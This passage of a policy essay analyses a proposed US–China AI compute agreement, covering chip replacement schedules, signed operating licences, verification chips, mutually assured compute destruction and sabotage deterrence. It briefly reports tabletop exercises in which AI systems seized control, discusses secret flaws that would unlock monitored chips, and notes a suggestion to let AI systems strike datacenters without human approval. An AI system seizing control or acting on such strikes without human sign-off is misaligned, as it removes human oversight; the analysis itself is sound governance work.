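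Operating capability changes less at first. A delay has no effect on it if B keeps its old chips running, but B loses four units if it has already removed them. In a dispute, A loses ten units if the disputed chips stay off. If one side announces a withdrawal or hides chips, no chips go offline until the other side responds. If A can switch off B's monitored chips in response, B could lose 4 of its 40 units early on, 20 in the middle and 36 near the end.

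An agreement might survive the discovery of a small violation. Aarne and Petrie think the two sides could recover if the cheater had not gained too large an advantage, and suggest that the cheater could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. But finding one secret datacenter would make the other side suspect there were more. Five hidden units would be much easier to forgive at the early stage, when A had 90 units of its own, than at the late stage, when it had ten.

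### Pausing and going back

The mildest response to a delay is for both sides to stop until the late one catches up. The pause has to cover new chips as well as replacements. If factories could keep selling new chips during a three-month pause, compute would grow by about 35% at the recent rate, and most of the increase would go to the side with the faster factories.

Long pauses are risky because agreements break down over time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that the START treaties lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises in which the players began by favouring a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, the players limited compute for some years without making much progress on AI safety. A new American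 administration then lifted the limits, and AI systems eventually seized control. About ten exercises designed by the plan's own team can't show how likely this is, but a change of government is an obvious way for a pause to end.

A pause therefore needs a time limit and an agreed next step. That step could be to let the waiting side unseal its old chips, which requires storing them under seal instead of destroying them. Suppose each side keeps its last two batches sealed, so that A has 20 units in reserve and B has 8. If A discovers five units that B has hidden at the late stage and both sides open their reserves, their breakout capabilities become 30 and 17 instead of 10 and 9, so B has 57% of A's capability rather than 90%.

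But a state willing to leave the agreement can also break the seals on its old chips. If both sides keep all their old chips, the replacement never reduces breakout capability. To reduce it, they would need to destroy the oldest sealed batch each time they sealed a new one. Some steps also can't be reversed, since nobody can uninvent an algorithm, as Kokotajlo says, and inspectors will remember the sites they visited.

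### Licences that the rival can withhold

An operating licence is a digitally signed code that a chip needs to keep working. If A's chips needed codes from B and vice versa, each could disable much of the other's compute by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie compare this stand-off to deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, but call it less explosive, "both literally and figuratively".

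Licences would not work well halfway through a replacement, because legacy chips don't need them. At the middle stage, B could switch off 50 of A's units, but those chips would already block forbidden work. A would lose half its lawful compute and keep all 50 units of its breakout capability. Licences would be much more useful if the new chips only reported what they did. B could then prevent A from using the 50 new units for forbidden work, although it still couldn't switch off A's legacy chips.

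The rules inside the chips could expire in a similar way. In one arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip would accept new rules only if every approving state had signed them, and each set would last for perhaps three months. If the states couldn't agree on the next set in time, the chips would stop working. To avoid this, the arrangement could let one state or a majority extend the current rules.

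If the United States and China are the only approvers, both versions have serious problems. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some datacenters. If an extension needs both signatures, either state can hold the other's chips hostage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which rules they were running, and that each state's signing device could number its signatures so that it couldn't issue two conflicting sets. They say the details need more research.

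Another option is to set fallback rules for chips whose permission has lapsed. These chips might still run approved models for customers but be blocked from AI research. Withholding a signature would then stop research without shutting down the banks and hospitals that used the same datacenters. Aarne and Petrie think fallback rules could make vetoes much more acceptable but would be very hard to build into the first generation of devices.

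### Chips that report and chips that refuse

If monitored chips report forbidden work but can't block it, a withdrawal at any stage leaves A with 100 units of breakout capability and B with 40. Aarne and Petrie call this stock a "compute overhang", because both sides' chips could begin forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. The overhang grows if the two sides add chips while the agreement lasts.

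*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which Tom Davidson wrote for the AI research group Forethought, estimates how dangerous this could become under Plan A. Software progress would pause from about 2030, while compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

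A 20-month replacement would create a smaller overhang, since compute would grow only about sevenfold at the recent rate. By the same rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion would be about four times as fast, taking three months instead of a year. That is still a good reason to limit the total compute that both sides run during the replacement.

Davidson would prevent the overhang by banning new compute while letting software advance slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative", but argues that better algorithms are harder to reverse than new datacenters. He also thinks extra compute could make AI safer, because developers with plenty to spare could use the best safety method even if it needed ten times as much compute.

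Forethought accepts that scaling up hardware is probably safer than scaling up software in that respect, and is unsure which approach is better overall. But governments that start without extra compute can add it later, while undoing an expansion would mean destroying very valuable datacenters. This argument is especially strong for a hardware replacement, because the two sides could replace every legacy chip without increasing their total compute.

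Chips that enforce the rules would largely remove the overhang. A state could not rewrite the rules by itself, so after withdrawing it would have to make new, unrestricted chips, which would give the other side time to react. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and these chips would impose something like a notice period even on a government that wanted to leave at once.

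However, the kind of secret flaw discussed earlier could free nearly all of a state's chips at once, whereas tampering with them one at a time would free only a few before the other side noticed. At the late stage, such a flaw would give B 40 units against A's 10, and A could not match this until its engineers found a way to unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

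Aarne and Petrie prefer verification-only chips, but would give up that preference if a cheater could gain a decisive edge within hours. They thought this implausible in April 2025, but Davidson's figures for 2040 come close to it. Their judgement would be more likely to hold if the two sides capped their total compute and finished the replacement within two years.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

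Plan A would give each side a way to destroy the other's new datacenters if the agreement failed. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo describes two methods and would use both:

- American chips would need regular codes from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States.
- The United States would build its new datacenters in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites with relatively little bloodshed.

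The second method is a backup in case somebody hacks the first. Kokotajlo expects that a datacenter's staff would destroy their own chips before the enemy arrived, which would serve the same purpose. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile attack on datacenters in Northern Virginia.

The scheme is meant to undo the growth in compute since the deal and return both sides to roughly where they started. It would not do this if the old chips were already gone. Destroying the new chips at the late stage would leave A with 10 units and B with 4. Destroying them at the middle stage would leave A with 50 and B with 20, all of them legacy chips that could do forbidden work. Plan A deals with this by having each country keep about as much compute as it had before the deal in "cold storage", safe from destruction.

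#### Would anyone use it?

Forethought argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that threats to destroy datacenters would enforce the agreement. A state refrains from a nuclear attack because its victim would retaliate. China would likewise refrain from destroying American datacenters, even if the United States had broken the agreement first, because it would then lose its own. It would suffer certain and immediate economic damage for an uncertain benefit, since the Americans might already have copied their best models and algorithms to a safe place.

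The stored compute makes this problem worse for China. In Davidson's account of the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Cold storage would preserve the old shares of 80% and 8%. If both sides destroyed each other's datacenters, China's compute would fall from 57% of America's to 10%, so China would have a strong reason not to carry out its threat.

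If an intelligence explosion took only days, a government that spent those days deliberating would act too late. The cheater might also have disabled the kill switches or flown in troops to defend its datacenters. If a third AI power, such as Europe, put some datacenters within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country alone could stop its project.

Destroying datacenters would not be enough, because surviving factories would soon make more chips and surviving robots would build more factories. Davidson concludes that by the late 2030s the two sides would have to destroy most of the physical economy. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb datacenters without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm disastrous, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's agreement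 in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, fears the opposite, that one side will act too soon. He describes the exposed datacenters as economic hostages. Nuclear forces can deter an attack because some would survive it, but a state with vulnerable datacenters might think it had to use them before it lost them. Its rival might seize or sabotage them first.

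Kokotajlo replies that he wants governments to lose so much by destroying compute that they would do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival on the verge of complete dominance. If they lost little, they would threaten to do it in disputes over tariffs. For lesser disputes, they would have tariffs, export controls and invitations to the Olympics.

Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours rapid AI development, and researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but they think it will probably be fine and are too afraid of wrecking their own economies. The United States goes ahead despite the threat, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo still considers this better than having no deal, because the world would have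 gained several years to study the risks.

That is a reasonable argument for preferring Plan A to an uncontrolled race. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to retire its legacy chips, because even if the argument is right, a rival could break the agreement and go unpunished as long as the danger seemed moderate.

The choice of host countries is also contentious. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a commenter, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacenters in their country. Kokotajlo answers that other countries would volunteer to host them in return for money and influence. But a host could destroy the datacenters on its territory, so he expects a lot of wrangling over who should have that power, and thinks this could prevent a deal.

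### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals can already deter each other without an agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, a state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI would expect other states to sabotage its project. Those states might start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, strike datacenters. The three consider such sabotage relatively easy, so they think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

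Sabotage differs from compute destruction mainly in that nobody has to agree to be vulnerable. A saboteur also keeps its own datacenters unless the victim retaliates, so it loses less by carrying out the threat. That makes the threat more believable, but also easier to use for other purposes. Governments that feared sabotage would have a reason to hide or fortify their datacenters, whereas Plan A would require them to leave the new ones exposed.

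Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The objections are that a government may not be able to observe how close a rival is to a dangerous AI system, that the red lines that would justify an attack are unclear, that an attack could escalate, and that AI projects differ in basic ways from nuclear arsenals. Supporters reply that MAIM could support international cooperation and verification.

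A staged replacement would answer some of these objections. Inspectors would make each side's work easier to observe, and a schedule with agreed numbers would set clearer limits than general fears about dominance do. But each side could still hack the other. If B stopped partway through, A might sabotage B's remaining legacy chips instead of waiting for talks, especially near the end, when a few sites would hold most of them.

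### What happens before anyone destroys anything

Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining and threats, with destruction as the last resort. The July 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* therefore asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critique doubts that a proper procedure for settling disputes would be easy to design, because one that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. If other countries had the deciding vote, the United States and China might both reject the result.

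In a follow-up comment, the critic adds that the two economies might depend on AI chips to different degrees. Suppose countries A and B have economies of the same size, and AI datacenters provide 30% of A's output but 10% of B's. If both lost all their datacenters, A's output would fall by 30% and B's by 10%, leaving B with the larger economy. If B's government cared more about outdoing A than about its own wealth, it could gain from triggering the destruction. In the critic's example China gains this way, although by Davidson's figures it would also lose most of its relative strength in compute. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly each side could rebuild.

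The critic's other worry is that AI provides no signal as clear as a missile launch. Radar can detect missiles, and each nuclear power knows the other has it. A dangerous AI project might look like ordinary research, and experts would probably disagree about it. Leaders on both sides would therefore suspect that somebody might trigger the destruction for an unrelated reason. The critic's example is an unstable American president.

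A member of the plan's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let governments handle cases one by one. Kokotajlo's fuller answer about signals is that, under Plan A, companies would publish the logs of their research datacenters as the work happened, so rival firms, scientists and foreign governments could all see a suspicious project at once. Competitors would have every reason to point out its dangers, as opposing lawyers do in a trial. He admits that regulators could still approve something dangerous, and says this is the team's greatest concern.

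Public logs would reveal disagreements sooner but would not settle them. Kokotajlo's answers also don't explain what would stop a state that depended less on AI from exploiting the destruction. Ensuring that the destruction would harm everyone does not solve this if one side would lose much less than the other.

The signal problem is easier in a hardware replacement because inspectors can count legacy chips still running after a deadline, and both sides know when an inspection has been refused. Before the first batch, the two governments could agree on how to respond to each violation, perhaps with a 30-day pause for a late batch and the right to reopen sealed chips after a second refused inspection. The agreement could not cover a state that had secretly learned to unlock its monitored chips, since that state would still meet every deadline. It would also be of little use if the two sides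 disagreed about the count and had nobody they both trusted to settle it.
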